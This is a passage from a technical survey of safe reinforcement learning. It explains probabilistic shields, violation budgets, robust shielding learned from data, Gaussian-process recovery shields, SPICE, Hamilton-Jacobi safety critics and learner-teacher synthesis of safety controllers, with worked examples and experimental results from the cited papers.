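In the chain, taking B in S0 adds 0.1, which uses up the whole allowance. Taking B again in S1 would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it, which is the second of the three answers above. But an agent that chooses randomly can still exceed the limit. Suppose it takes B in S0 with probability 0.5, which adds 0.05, and then always takes B in S1. Runs that began with A reach a tally of 0.1 and those that began with B reach 0.095, so the shield permits both. The total probability of failure by then is 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.145.

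The *pessimistic shield* assumes the most dangerous behaviour everywhere else. It uses the highest possible risk instead of the lowest, and tracks how much the agent's choices have reduced it. The shield permits only the safest actions until the reduction is large enough to guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. In the chain, the highest possible risk is 0.344, so the agent has to remove 0.244. Taking A three times removes exactly that much, and the shield then permits B in S3, after which the agent has no chance to take B again.

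The two examples show how differently the rules behave, here for agents that do not choose at random:

| Shield | Chain, limit 0.1 | Highest risk | Two roads, limit 0.5 | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule, ε equal to the limit | B in every state | 0.344 | reckless on neither road | 0 |
| Optimistic | B once | 0.1 | reckless on both roads | 1 |
| Pessimistic | B only in S3, after three As | 0.1 | reckless on neither road | 0 |

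Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, and that the pessimistic shield makes every policy safe. However, the optimistic shield guarantees safety only in the weak sense that the choices in any single run could belong to some safe policy. The pessimistic shield may block any choice as long as the choices so far could belong to an unsafe policy. The local rule of Jansen and colleagues does not always meet even these weak conditions. All three take little computation, since the tallies need only one update per step.

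### Saturated shields

Between these extremes are shields that are safe but would become unsafe if they permitted any further policy. Heck and colleagues call them *saturated*. On the two roads, one saturated shield permits reckless driving only on the left and another only on the right. Others permit it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. Every model has at least one saturated shield and usually many. None of them permits everything that the others do, so choosing one requires deciding which safe policies matter most.

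Heck and colleagues let recorded behaviour decide. Their method builds a shield from a log of an agent's choices:

1. Start with a shield that permits only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice in the log, together with the history that led to it, and add it to the permitted ones.
3. Calculate the highest risk that any agent could now reach under the shield.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is within the limit, and undo it otherwise.

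The shield is safe after every round, and with more data it approaches a saturated shield. The order of the log affects which actions the shield can permit. If the first entry is reckless driving on the left road, the shield can never permit reckless driving on the right road, even if the agent later needs it there much more often.

The method can also start without a log and update the shield between runs. The shield then blocks each new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it. Updating the shield during a run would avoid this delay but make the shield unsafe. If two runs started from the same shield, it could allow reckless driving on the left in one and on the right in the other.

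To test these shields, Heck and colleagues used simulated grid worlds and a device that serves requests on battery power. The following results are for agents trained to maximise reward without regard to safety:

| Shield | Drone, limit 0.2: risk | Choices permitted | Battery device, limit 0.05: risk | Choices permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.479 | 100% |
| Safest actions only | 0 | 21% | 0 | 77% |
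| Local rule (fixed margin above the safest) | 0.240 | about 100% | 0.479 | about 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | about 100% | 0.161 | about 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% | 0 | 77% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% | 0.050 | 85% |
| Built while running | 0.160 | 54% | 0.047 | 84% |
| Built from a log, ignoring history | 0.054 | 24% | 0.044 | 84% |

The pessimistic shield was no more useful than permitting only the safest actions. The local rule often behaved like either the pessimistic shield or no shield, which makes its threshold hard to set. Only the constructed shields used the allowed risk without exceeding it.

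The constructed shields did not always permit the most choices. With a drone that chose its actions at random and a limit of 0.2, the shield built from a log permitted 72% of choices and the version that ignored history permitted 81%, compared with 84% under the local rule, which happened to stay within the limit. This is probably because a random agent seldom repeats an exact history, so what the shield learns from one run rarely applies to the next. The constructed shields also used more memory, up to about 430 megabytes, but handled at least 700 choices per second in the main tests.

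A shield that ignores history is similar to the multi-strategies mentioned earlier, which fix a set of permitted actions for each state. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) computes such sets directly instead of building them up from a log. Its program maximises the number of permitted state–action pairs while ensuring that every policy restricted to those pairs meets the specification. In the chain, the best solution permits A in all four states and B in only one. The choice of state for B doesn't affect the count, but an engineer can express a preference by giving the pairs different weights.

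The method also works when the probabilities are known only as ranges. In one example, a robot can reach its goal by a fast action that succeeds with probability 0.78, or by a slower action that it has to use twice. If each probability could be off by 0.1 and the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.65, the program permits only the fast action. It permits both if the possible error is reduced to 0.05 or the required probability is lowered to 0.6. Huynh and colleagues applied the method to models with hundreds of thousands of states.

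### Violation budgets

All these shields have to guess or fix in advance how the agent will use its allowance. Another approach is to make the agent declare it. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) give the agent a *violation budget*, the probability of harm that it may still incur. It starts at the threshold. At every step, the agent chooses an action a and also assigns a budget v(s′) to each state that could come next. The shield permits this combined choice if it meets two conditions:

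1. Each next state receives at least its lowest achievable risk, so v(s′) ≥ V(s′). A bad state must therefore receive 1.
2. The average budget does not exceed the current budget y, so Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ≤ y.

Once the next state is known, the budget assigned to it becomes the current budget. The agent may also choose at random among several such combinations, as long as the second condition holds on average.

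In the chain, the agent starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B in S0, it has to assign 1 to the failure state, which uses 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 and leaves nothing for S1, so it can never take B again. If it takes A instead, it can pass the full 0.1 on to S1. With an initial budget of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, it could take B in S0 and still have 0.1 for S1, which is enough to take B once more.

If the budget starts at 0.1, at most a tenth of all runs reach a bad state. This is because the average budget over all possible runs never rises, and every run that reaches a bad state has a budget of 1 there, so if more than a tenth did, the average would exceed 0.1. The permitted set is also never empty. The current budget is always at least V(s), so the agent can take the safest action and assign each next state its lowest achievable risk.

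Conversely, the shield allows any safe policy if the agent assigns each next state the policy's actual probability of harm from there. These probabilities average to the policy's current risk, so they satisfy the second condition.

The budget shield makes every compliant policy safe and rules out no safe one. This does not contradict the theorem of Heck and colleagues, because the budget shield receives information that their shields do not. In the two-road example, the agent has to divide its budget before it knows which road it will be on. Assigning 1 to the left road and 0 to the right lets it drive recklessly only on the left, and the reverse assignment lets it drive recklessly only on the right. Assigning 0.5 to each lets it drive recklessly with probability 0.5 on either road. The declared budgets therefore distinguish the policy that is reckless only on the left from the one that is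 reckless only on the right before the car is on a road. In the setting of Heck and colleagues, these two policies look identical until then.

However, this shield cannot be placed between an arbitrary agent and its environment without modification, because something has to choose the budgets as well as the actions. If a fixed formula chose the budgets, the result would be an ordinary shield of the kind that Heck and colleagues study, and in some models it would again have to block safe policies. An agent that learns to divide its budget avoids this problem, but it has to choose an extra number for every possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used a heuristic for these choices in their experiments. The proof that the best safe policy is available does not ensure that such an agent will find it.

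The shield stays safe even if V is only an upper estimate of the lowest achievable risk, but the agent may then lose some reward. Suppose the total reward always lies between −B and B, the estimate is at most e too high in any state, and the threshold exceeds the estimated risk at the start by m. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 2B · e/(e + m). With e = 0.01 and m = 0.04, this bound is a fifth of the range of rewards. Guaranteeing a small loss therefore requires a very precise estimate when the threshold is close to the lowest achievable risk.

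*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced an earlier version of this approach for finite models with known probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) replaces the calculated risks with a learned estimate, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate. Its theory covers only deterministic environments, where each action leads to a single next state and the allowed risk does not have to be divided. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keep the calculation but allow each probability to lie anywhere in a range estimated from data. The second condition must then hold for the least favourable probabilities in the range.

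## Learning a model from data and computing the guard from it

All the guards described so far need a model that someone supplies. An engineer may know exactly what counts as a collision and still not know how often the brakes fail or how far a robot slips. The usual remedy is a loop:

1. Collect data on what follows each action in each state.
2. Fit a model with an error estimate, such as a range for each probability.
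3. Compute the guard for the worst model that the data still allow.
4. Act under this guard, add the new data and return to step 2.

The data need not contain any crashes, because an engineer can measure brake failures in an empty car park and use them to calculate how likely the car is to hit a wall.

### How the guard loosens with more data

The car with imperfect brakes needed three free cells at speed 2 to keep its collision risk below 1 in 10,000. That calculation used a known failure probability of 0.001. Suppose the engineer instead has to estimate this probability from tests.

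The *Clopper–Pearson interval* is a standard range for an unknown probability. If the true failure probability were at the interval's upper end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer; if it were at the lower end, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more. Such an interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. After n tests without a failure, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n.

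| Tests | Failures | Estimate | 95% interval | Free cells required, using the estimate | Free cells required, using the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 11.6% | 1 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.6% | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% | 3 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.18% | 3 | 3 |

The worst-case guard starts out very conservative and becomes correct somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tests. The guard based on the estimate is too permissive at first. After 100 tests without a failure, the estimated probability of brake failure is zero, so the guard allows the car to drive at speed 2 with one free cell, where the true risk is 2 in 1,000, twenty times the limit.

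A real model has many unknown probabilities, and the guard is sound only if all the intervals are right. For 1,000 intervals and 95% confidence overall, each may be wrong with probability at most 0.00005. The upper end after n tests without a failure then rises from 3.7/n to 10.6/n. Reaching the same upper end as before therefore takes a little under three times as many tests per action, which is a moderate increase.

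### Robust shielding

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use such intervals to compute their shield, which gives the agent a violation budget. The lowest achievable risk becomes

V(s) = minₐ max_P Σ P(s′) V(s′),

where the maximum runs over all probabilities that lie in the intervals for s and a and add up to 1. They prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield keeps the risk within the limit in the real environment.

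This guarantee involves two percentages. The risk limit, say 5%, applies to runs of the agent, while the confidence, say 95%, applies to the data set. If the data set falls in the remaining 5%, the risk may exceed its limit in every run from then on.

In the experiments, the program sampled every action in every state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times, computed the shield from the samples and then trained the agent under it. One task was a version of Pac-Man with a single ghost, where the safety model left out the coins and had 4,624 states. Another was a grid with bombs. One specification for it required, with probability 0.99, that if a robot stepped on a bomb, it would reach a medic within ten steps and stay there for one more.

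They compared their robust shield with one that treated the estimated probabilities as exact. That second shield often earned a high reward, but with small and moderate numbers of samples it frequently missed the required level of safety. The robust shield met that level throughout. It earned less reward at first, but with more samples its reward came close to that of a shield computed from the true probabilities. In a version of Pac-Man where the player sometimes slips, the smallest samples produced no robust shield because the intervals were too wide for any policy to meet the limit.

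The point estimates fail because a dangerous action can look safe by chance. If an action causes a crash 10% of the time and the simulator tries it 20 times, there is a 12% chance that no crash occurs. In a model with 1,000 such actions, about 120 look perfectly safe, and a guard based on the estimates permits them.

Each evaluation in the experiments used only 15 episodes, too few to check a 5% limit with any precision. The main support for the robust shield is therefore the proof.

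Samples also cannot prove that a crash is impossible, however often an action has been harmless. If the engineer does not know which transitions exist, the worst model consistent with the data allows a small chance of a crash at every step, so a crash becomes nearly certain over unlimited time. For their proof, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that every transition has at least some minimum probability.

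The minimum probability assumed for any possible outcome has to be correct. If it is set at 1%, 368 tests with the same outcome are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that no other outcome is possible. But brakes that fail once in 1,000 uses have a 69% chance of passing all 368 tests, and the guard would then be computed as if they never fail.

### Learning the model while the agent acts

A simulator that can start in any state and crash without harm is not always available. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to collect its data in the real environment. They assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. The agent starts without data, and after every 1,000 episodes the program updates its estimates of the probabilities and recomputes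 the shield.

The shield permits an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, it permits those whose probability is within one percentage point of the highest. At the start nearly every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly relies on this second rule.

A robust shield can block a safe action simply because the agent hasn't tested it enough. If an action's estimated crash probability is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the shield uses the upper end of the interval and blocks the action. The agent then never tries it, so the interval never narrows and the action stays blocked, even if the true probability is 11%. An *optimistic* shield uses the lower end instead. It would permit the action and let the agent learn more about it, but this would lead to more accidents if the true probability is 29%.

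Brorholt and colleagues keep the robust shield, but in 5% of steps the agent picks at random from all actions, including the forbidden ones. Without these random steps, the agent eventually stopped exploring once the shield had found one acceptable route, which kept it from discovering better routes in two of the five test environments. With the random steps, the shield no longer protects the agent at every step, so the method suits tasks where an occasional violation is tolerable.

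Two of the environments show how much depends on the length of the lookahead. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at each of its 100 steps. In "gravity", it earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a well that can pull it in. The figures are averages over 100 repetitions:

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads: reward | Unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Unsafe episodes |
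|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9.57 | 40.1% | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

An agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.86 in gravity, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. Not knowing the probabilities reduced the agent's reward by more than half at almost the same level of safety.

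Robust estimates did not always lead to safer policies. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% that the shield allows for a single decision. The agent had found a mediocre route early and collected data on it, which narrowed the route's intervals. The route then looked safer than the alternatives, so the shield kept the agent on it. Updating the shield more often did not always help either. Updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced unsafe episodes from 3.9% to none in the gravity environment, but raised them from 4.5% to 9.7% in another.

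### Unknown motion and a known way back

Continuous motion has no list of transitions to count. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) instead learns the motion with a *Gaussian process*, a method that predicts an unknown function's value as a normal distribution. The distribution is narrow near earlier measurements and wide far from them, so its width gives an estimate of the model's error.

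The shield is the run-time check with a fallback controller, but it uses learned predictions instead of calculated reachable sets. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state, and its uncertainty carries over to the next prediction. The shield permits an action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe region and the last one also lies in a known set from which the fallback can keep the system safe forever.

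As data accumulate, the ellipsoids shrink and the agent can move further from the known set. A formula gives the ellipsoids directly. The alternative is to simulate random futures, but confirming a risk below 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence would require about 46,000 of them to be free of violations at every step.

The risk allowed at each step adds up over a run. In a test with a hopping robot, Goodall allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step for 1,000 steps. This guarantees a safe run with probability at least 90%, provided that the model's error estimates are reliable and its predictions stay close to normal distributions.

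The size of the ellipsoids is worth checking when building this guard, because it is calculated from the normal distribution of a single variable. That calculation is right for one straight boundary at one moment, but it understates the chance that the true state lies outside the whole ellipsoid. For a system with four state variables and a stated risk of 1 in 100,000, this happens about once in 900 cases.

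By the end of training, the shielded agents were safe in every test on all ten tasks. In one obstacle course, a learner with a cost limit scored 34.2 but violated the safety condition every time, while the shielded learner scored 22.9 without a violation. The shielded agents did commit violations early in training, before their models became accurate.

On the hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot still earned the full reward for staying upright. The known safe set was too small for the agent to leave it and return. Goodall derived the fallback controller from a linear approximation of the simulator's dynamics, so it required knowledge of the motion that the agent was supposed to learn.

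### Separate data for growing and certifying

If a program searches the data for the largest set of states that looks safe, the set it finds tends to include states that look safe only by chance. The same data therefore cannot serve as evidence that the set is safe.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) therefore use two data sets in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. They look for a *probabilistic controlled invariant set*, a set of states from each of which some policy can keep the system inside the set for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. It is a counterpart of the winning region, but its guarantee covers only a limited time and allows a small risk of leaving the set.

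They assume a *linear Markov decision process*, in which the probability that action u in state x leads into any set A is

P(A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u)ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u)ν_d(A).

The engineer supplies the features φ, and the weights ν are unknown. This does not mean that the system moves in straight lines. It means that the chance of staying safe after an action is a weighted sum of known features, so a regression can estimate it and data from one state also help to predict others. The guard uses the cautious value

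θ̂ · φ(x, u) − βσ(x, u),

where θ̂ contains the fitted weights, σ is large for actions unlike those in the data, and β sets the confidence.

The procedure has two stages:

1. **Growing.** Start with all the states that satisfy the safety condition. Remove those whose cautious chance of staying in the set for N steps is below 1 − ε. Repeat with the smaller set until nothing changes.
2. **Certifying.** Collect fresh data in independent runs. Use them to calculate the cautious values for this one fixed set. Accept the set if every state in it passes, and otherwise keep the old guard.

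The usual confidence level applies to the test because the fresh data did not influence the choice of the set. The runs must be independent, so the argument fails if the policy that collects the certifying data depends on the current learner or its guard.

Each later update needs fresh data, and even then the risks of error add up. A designer who plans 20 updates and wants 95% confidence in all of them needs 99.75% confidence in each.

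Hashimoto and colleagues tested a guard of this kind on a simulated car that has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. It must stay within limits on position and speed. They counted a run as safe if it had no violation in 4,000 training steps:

| Learning algorithm | Safe runs without guard | Safe runs with guard | Reached the goal without guard | Reached the goal with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
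| DQN (neural network) | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA (linear) | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The guard may have held back the second learner because the car needs speed to climb the hill, and fast motion takes it close to the limits. The experiment tests the guard's usefulness more than its certificate, because the confidence term was set by a tuning parameter and the 108 features only approximate the car's motion.

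### SPICE and weakest preconditions

A model of a single step is easier to learn than a long-term risk, but a guard has to account for later steps too. Edsger Dijkstra's *weakest precondition* solves a similar problem in program verification. It is the least restrictive condition on a program's input that ensures a desired output. For a program that adds 1 to x, the weakest precondition for a positive result is x > −1.

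Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022), in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*, apply this to a learned model. The program is the model, its inputs are the current state and the planned actions, and the desired output is a series of safe states. Their method, SPICE, works as follows:

1. Run a random policy and record what happens.
2. Fit a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action.
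3. Approximate the model near the current state and the proposed action by a linear formula with an error bound.
4. Write down the condition that all states within the chosen horizon are safe. Working backwards, replace each future state by its formula, with the error at its worst, until only the current state and the actions remain.
5. Find the action closest to the proposed one for which some later actions satisfy this condition, and take it.
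6. Add the new data, refit the model and continue training the policy inside the model.

Their example is a car with a speed limit of 1 and a current speed of 0.9. In each step, acceleration a changes the speed by 0.1a, with an error of at most 0.01. For a horizon of two steps, both future speeds must be at most 1:

- v₁ ≤ 1 and v₂ ≤ 1.
- Replacing v₂ gives v₁ ≤ 1 and v₁ + 0.1a₁ + 0.01 ≤ 1.
- Replacing v₁ gives 0.91 + 0.1a₀ ≤ 1 and 0.92 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ ≤ 1.

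The first inequality means a₀ ≤ 0.9 and the second means a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8. If the agent proposes a₀ = 1, the shield reduces it to 0.9, provided the car can brake slightly in the next step. Anderson and colleagues give 0.8, which is the answer if the car can only coast or accelerate in that step.

When the formulas are linear and the safe region is bounded by straight lines, step 5 is a small optimisation problem that a computer solves quickly. If the safe region consists of several pieces of this kind, SPICE requires the system to stay within one piece for the whole horizon, which rules out some safe plans but keeps the number of conditions manageable.

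Suppose each prediction is off by more than the error bound with probability at most δ. Then, for any i up to the horizon, the system is still safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ. For δ = 0.001 and five steps, this probability is at least 99.5%. As with any finite horizon, the guarantee doesn't cover later steps.

On ten simulated tasks, Anderson and colleagues counted safety violations during training. They compared SPICE with a learner under a cost limit and with one that used a safety critic, a learned estimate of long-term danger:

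| Task | Cost limit | Safety critic | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Obstacle, second version | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| All ten tasks | 13,727 | 8,181 | 4,607 |

They report an average reduction in violations of 73% compared with the safety critic, with every task weighted equally. The total number of violations fell by 44%. The critic did better on three tasks, possibly because it can account for dangers beyond the horizon or because the linear approximation was too crude for those tasks. Some tasks still had more than 1,000 violations, which shows that a system can be far from safe even when the calculation on its learned model is sound.

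### Where the first safe data come from

The loop at the start of this section is incomplete. A safe agent needs a guard, and learning the guard requires data, but someone or something has to act to produce the first data before the guard exists.

Without prior knowledge, an agent cannot guarantee safety while it learns. For example, suppose an agent with no data must choose between actions A and B, and it could be in either of two worlds. In the first, only A causes a crash, and in the second, only B does. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it crashes with probability p in the first world and 1 − p in the second, so its risk is at least 50% in one of them. Data on other actions help only if the agent knows how those actions relate to A and B.

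Every method in this section therefore brings in knowledge from outside, or accepts some early accidents:

| Method | Source of the first data | Knowledge required beforehand | Protection at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding | Simulator | Possible transitions, or their minimum probability | Full, at the stated confidence |
| Adaptive shielding | The agent's own attempts | Possible transitions | Weak |
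| Gaussian-process shielding | Random actions, then guarded runs | Fallback controller and a set where it is safe | Weak until the model is accurate |
| Certified invariant sets | Guarded runs inside a small initial set | Features, and the initial set with its safe actions | Full inside the initial set, up to the allowed risk |
| SPICE | Random policy | The safe region and a suitable kind of model | None in the first round |

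If the data come from a **simulator**, accidents during learning harm nobody, but the confidence level then applies only to the simulator. If the simulated road is drier than the real one, more samples increase confidence in a braking distance that is too short for the real road.

Logs of earlier operation come from the real world, but they cover only what earlier operators did. If no driver ever accelerated near the wall, the interval for the probability of each outcome runs from 0 to 1, and a robust guard has to forbid accelerating there. This is safe, but it can leave the new agent little better than the old drivers.

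A **known safe controller** lets the agent collect data from the start. The agent stays where the controller can bring it back to safety, learns how the system behaves there, and gradually extends the region. How far the region can grow depends on the controller, as with the hopping robot. The method also requires the system to behave similarly just outside the known region, which a patch of ice on a road would violate.

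Rare dangers still take a lot of data to rule out, whatever its source. To show with the interval used above that the probability of a failure is below 1 in 10,000, an engineer needs about 37,000 tests with no failures. The test conditions must also resemble those in which the agent will work. None of the intervals in this section covers a change that happens after the last measurement, such as brake wear.

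## Learning the guard itself

Instead of learning a model and computing a guard from it, a program can learn directly which actions to permit. This is attractive when the environment is hard to model, as with a four-legged robot on rough ground. But a learned guard is rarely right everywhere, and how far anyone can trust it depends largely on the signal it learns from:

| Training signal | Knowledge required | Violations during training | Guarantee that remains |
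|---|---|---|---|
| A safety margin for each state | The objective, as a number | Often many, so usually in a simulator | None for a neural network without a further check |
| Counterexamples from a reasoning program | The objective and a full model | None | Full, if the model is right |
| Simulated emergency manoeuvres | The objective and data on the system's motion | None on the real system | Statistical |
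| Broken rules | The rules, but not how to read the observations | Some, mostly early | Correct masks if the program reads the observation correctly |
| Catastrophes | Which action caused each one | One for each dangerous action in each state | No mistake happens twice |
| Scores of attempted actions | The form of the score | At most one per unknown parameter | Full for actions that the data certify |

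### Two unequal errors

A learned guard can permit an unsafe action (a false permission) or forbid a safe one (a false refusal). A false refusal usually reduces reward somewhat, while a false permission can cause a crash. A single false permission also breaks the inductive argument on which every guard relies, because the agent may then enter a state with no safe action. An agent that maximises reward is likely to exploit false permissions, since dangerous actions are often the fast ones. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a guard's safety. A guard that is right about 99.9% of actions can fail on every trip if the other 0.1% lie on the shortest route.

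The agent discovers a false permission by crashing, but it never discovers a false refusal, because the guard stops it from trying the action. False refusals can also cause danger, for example when the guard forbids full braking and no other action is safe.

Most learned guards produce a number and permit an action if the number is above a threshold. Suppose the number is the probability p that the action is safe, a safe action gains G and an unsafe one loses L. Permitting the action gains more than it loses on average if pG > (1 − p)L. With G = 1 and L = 1,000, p has to exceed 99.9%. The threshold only works if the probabilities are accurate. If actions rated 99.9% safe are actually safe 98% of the time, the guard permits 20 times as many unsafe actions as intended.

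### Safety critics

Let h(s) be a safety margin that is negative exactly when state s violates the objective, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus half a metre. A safety critic estimates V(s), the lowest margin that will occur from s onwards if the agent acts as safely as possible. For an environment without randomness, it satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = min{h(s), maxₐ V(s′)},

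where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The worst moment is either now or still to come. *CrossSafe* (2026) calls the learned function an "HJ safety critic", after Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so many comfortable steps could make up for one collision. With a minimum, they cannot.

For the car driving towards a wall, let h be the number of free cells, which is negative if the car overshoots. With 5 free cells at speed 4, full braking takes h to 2, then 0, then −1, so V is already −1 while h is still 5. In general, with d free cells at speed v, V = d − v(v − 1)/2. The guard that permits an action if V(s′) ≥ 0 is the one the backward algorithm computed.

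However, the equation has other solutions. A function that equals −100 in every state satisfies it too, as long as no margin is lower than that, and a learner that started there would never leave. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For an action, the equation becomes

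Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{h(s), maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)}.

Applying the right-hand side to two different estimates shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) explains that γ can be read as the probability that the episode continues. The learner needs no model because it uses the s, a, s′ and margin observed after each step to move Q(s, a) a little towards the right-hand side. The guard permits a if Q(s, a) ≥ 0.

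The discount makes distant crashes count for less. With γ = 0.8, the car with 5 free cells at speed 4 has a value of about 0.81, so it looks safe although it cannot avoid the wall. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.90. Mixing in the current margin can only raise the value, so every error that the discount causes is a false permission. The error vanishes as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted equations change the original problem's meaning, and proposes one that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

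Randomness causes a similar problem. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026), the critic's value is computed for the worst disturbance but averaged over the remaining randomness. Suppose an action leaves a margin of 5 metres in 99 cases out of 100 and −10 metres in the remaining case. The average is 4.85 metres, so the guard permits an action that causes a crash 1% of the time.

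Rao and colleagues train the critic alongside the policy, to evaluate that policy instead of the safest possible one. This makes the guard more conservative, since a state can be unsafe under the current policy but safe under a better one. Their convergence proof covers finite tables. In their experiments with neural networks, the trained agents had close to zero violations, which is a good result but not the absolute safety that the theory guarantees.

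The critic learns where danger begins by passing negative margins back to earlier states, so the learner has to visit some violations or extrapolate to them, even though an engineer can calculate a margin without crashing anything. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a good estimate needs many samples, which makes safety hard to guarantee when the number of attempts is limited.

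### Predicting a fall

The distance to the ground gives little warning that a walking robot has begun to stumble. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) therefore trained a critic only on whether the robot fails. A state gets the label 1 if the simulated four-legged robot keeps going for the next H steps, and 0 if a failure ends the run within that time. Failures further in the future get less weight, because it is less certain that the state made them unavoidable.

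As the robot improves, failures become rare and the training data consist almost entirely of safe walking. Ju and colleagues therefore store unsafe examples separately and add a fixed share of them to every batch. They also train several critics from different starting points and rely mainly on the most pessimistic ones.

The shield changes the proposed action just enough to keep the predicted safety from falling too fast, much like a barrier function. When the critics disagree, it makes a smaller correction. This prevents large corrections based on unreliable predictions, but it also weakens the shield in unfamiliar situations, where the robot may need it most. The pessimistic estimate partly compensates by triggering corrections earlier.

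The robot trained on flat ground, and the tests added pushes, uneven terrain and noise in its actions. In all these settings, the guarded robot succeeded more often than both an unguarded robot and one with a learned barrier function that looked only one step ahead. The best horizon was 25 steps, or half a second. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and intervened too often.

The robot has to fall many times to produce the labels, so this training should be done in a simulator. The resulting guard has no formal guarantee, and even a perfect critic would only rule out failures in the next half second.

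### A learner and a teacher

If a program can reason about the environment, it can supply better examples than crashes. Neider and Markgraf (2019), in *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers*, use this for games with infinitely many positions, where the backward algorithm may never finish. A learner proposes a set W of positions, and a second program, the teacher, checks four conditions:

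1. W contains every starting position.
2. W contains no violation.
3. Wherever the agent moves next, at least one of its moves stays in W.
4. Wherever the environment moves next, all of its moves stay in W.

If all four conditions hold, the agent can stay in W forever, and the guard permits exactly the moves that keep it there. The teacher checks each condition with a solver for logical formulas, so it needs no correct answer in advance. The solver either confirms the condition or finds a counterexample, which is a position where the condition fails. The learner's next proposal must agree with all the counterexamples so far.

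In Neider and Markgraf's example, a robot moves one unit left or right along a line each turn. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1 and must never go below 0. The robot chooses the direction when its position, rounded down, is even. Otherwise the environment chooses.

| Proposed set | Condition that fails | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 must be in the set |
| The whole line | 2 | −1 must not be in the set |
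| 0 ≤ x < 1 | 3 | If 0 is in the set, −1 or 1 must be too |
| 0 ≤ x < 2 | 4 | If 1 is in the set, 0 and 2 must be too |
| 0 ≤ x < 3 | none | – |

The third and fourth counterexamples show only how one position depends on others. An ordinary classifier could not use them because they do not label any position as safe or unsafe. Neider and Markgraf adapted an algorithm for *decision trees*, which classify a position through yes-or-no questions such as "is x less than 3?". The tree generalises from single positions to whole intervals, and people can read it.

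The accepted guard is safe but not the most permissive. The environment can never push the robot below 0 from a position of 1 or more, so the true winning region is every position from 0 upwards, but the learned guard forbids the robot from moving right from position 2. The teacher rejects any guard that permits an unsafe move, but it can accept one that forbids safe moves, as long as the robot always has a move.

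If some decision tree built from the available questions describes a solution, the procedure finds one after finitely many proposals. Otherwise it may run forever, and no algorithm can solve every game of this kind. The program solved 10 of 12 benchmark games within the 15-minute limit. It solved each of the seven robot-motion games in under 8 seconds, with 4 to 61 proposals and trees of 2 to 12 questions.

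Training causes no violations, since the robot never moves. The full guarantee still holds because the teacher checks the final answer, however the learner arrived at it. The drawback is that the teacher needs a complete model to do this.

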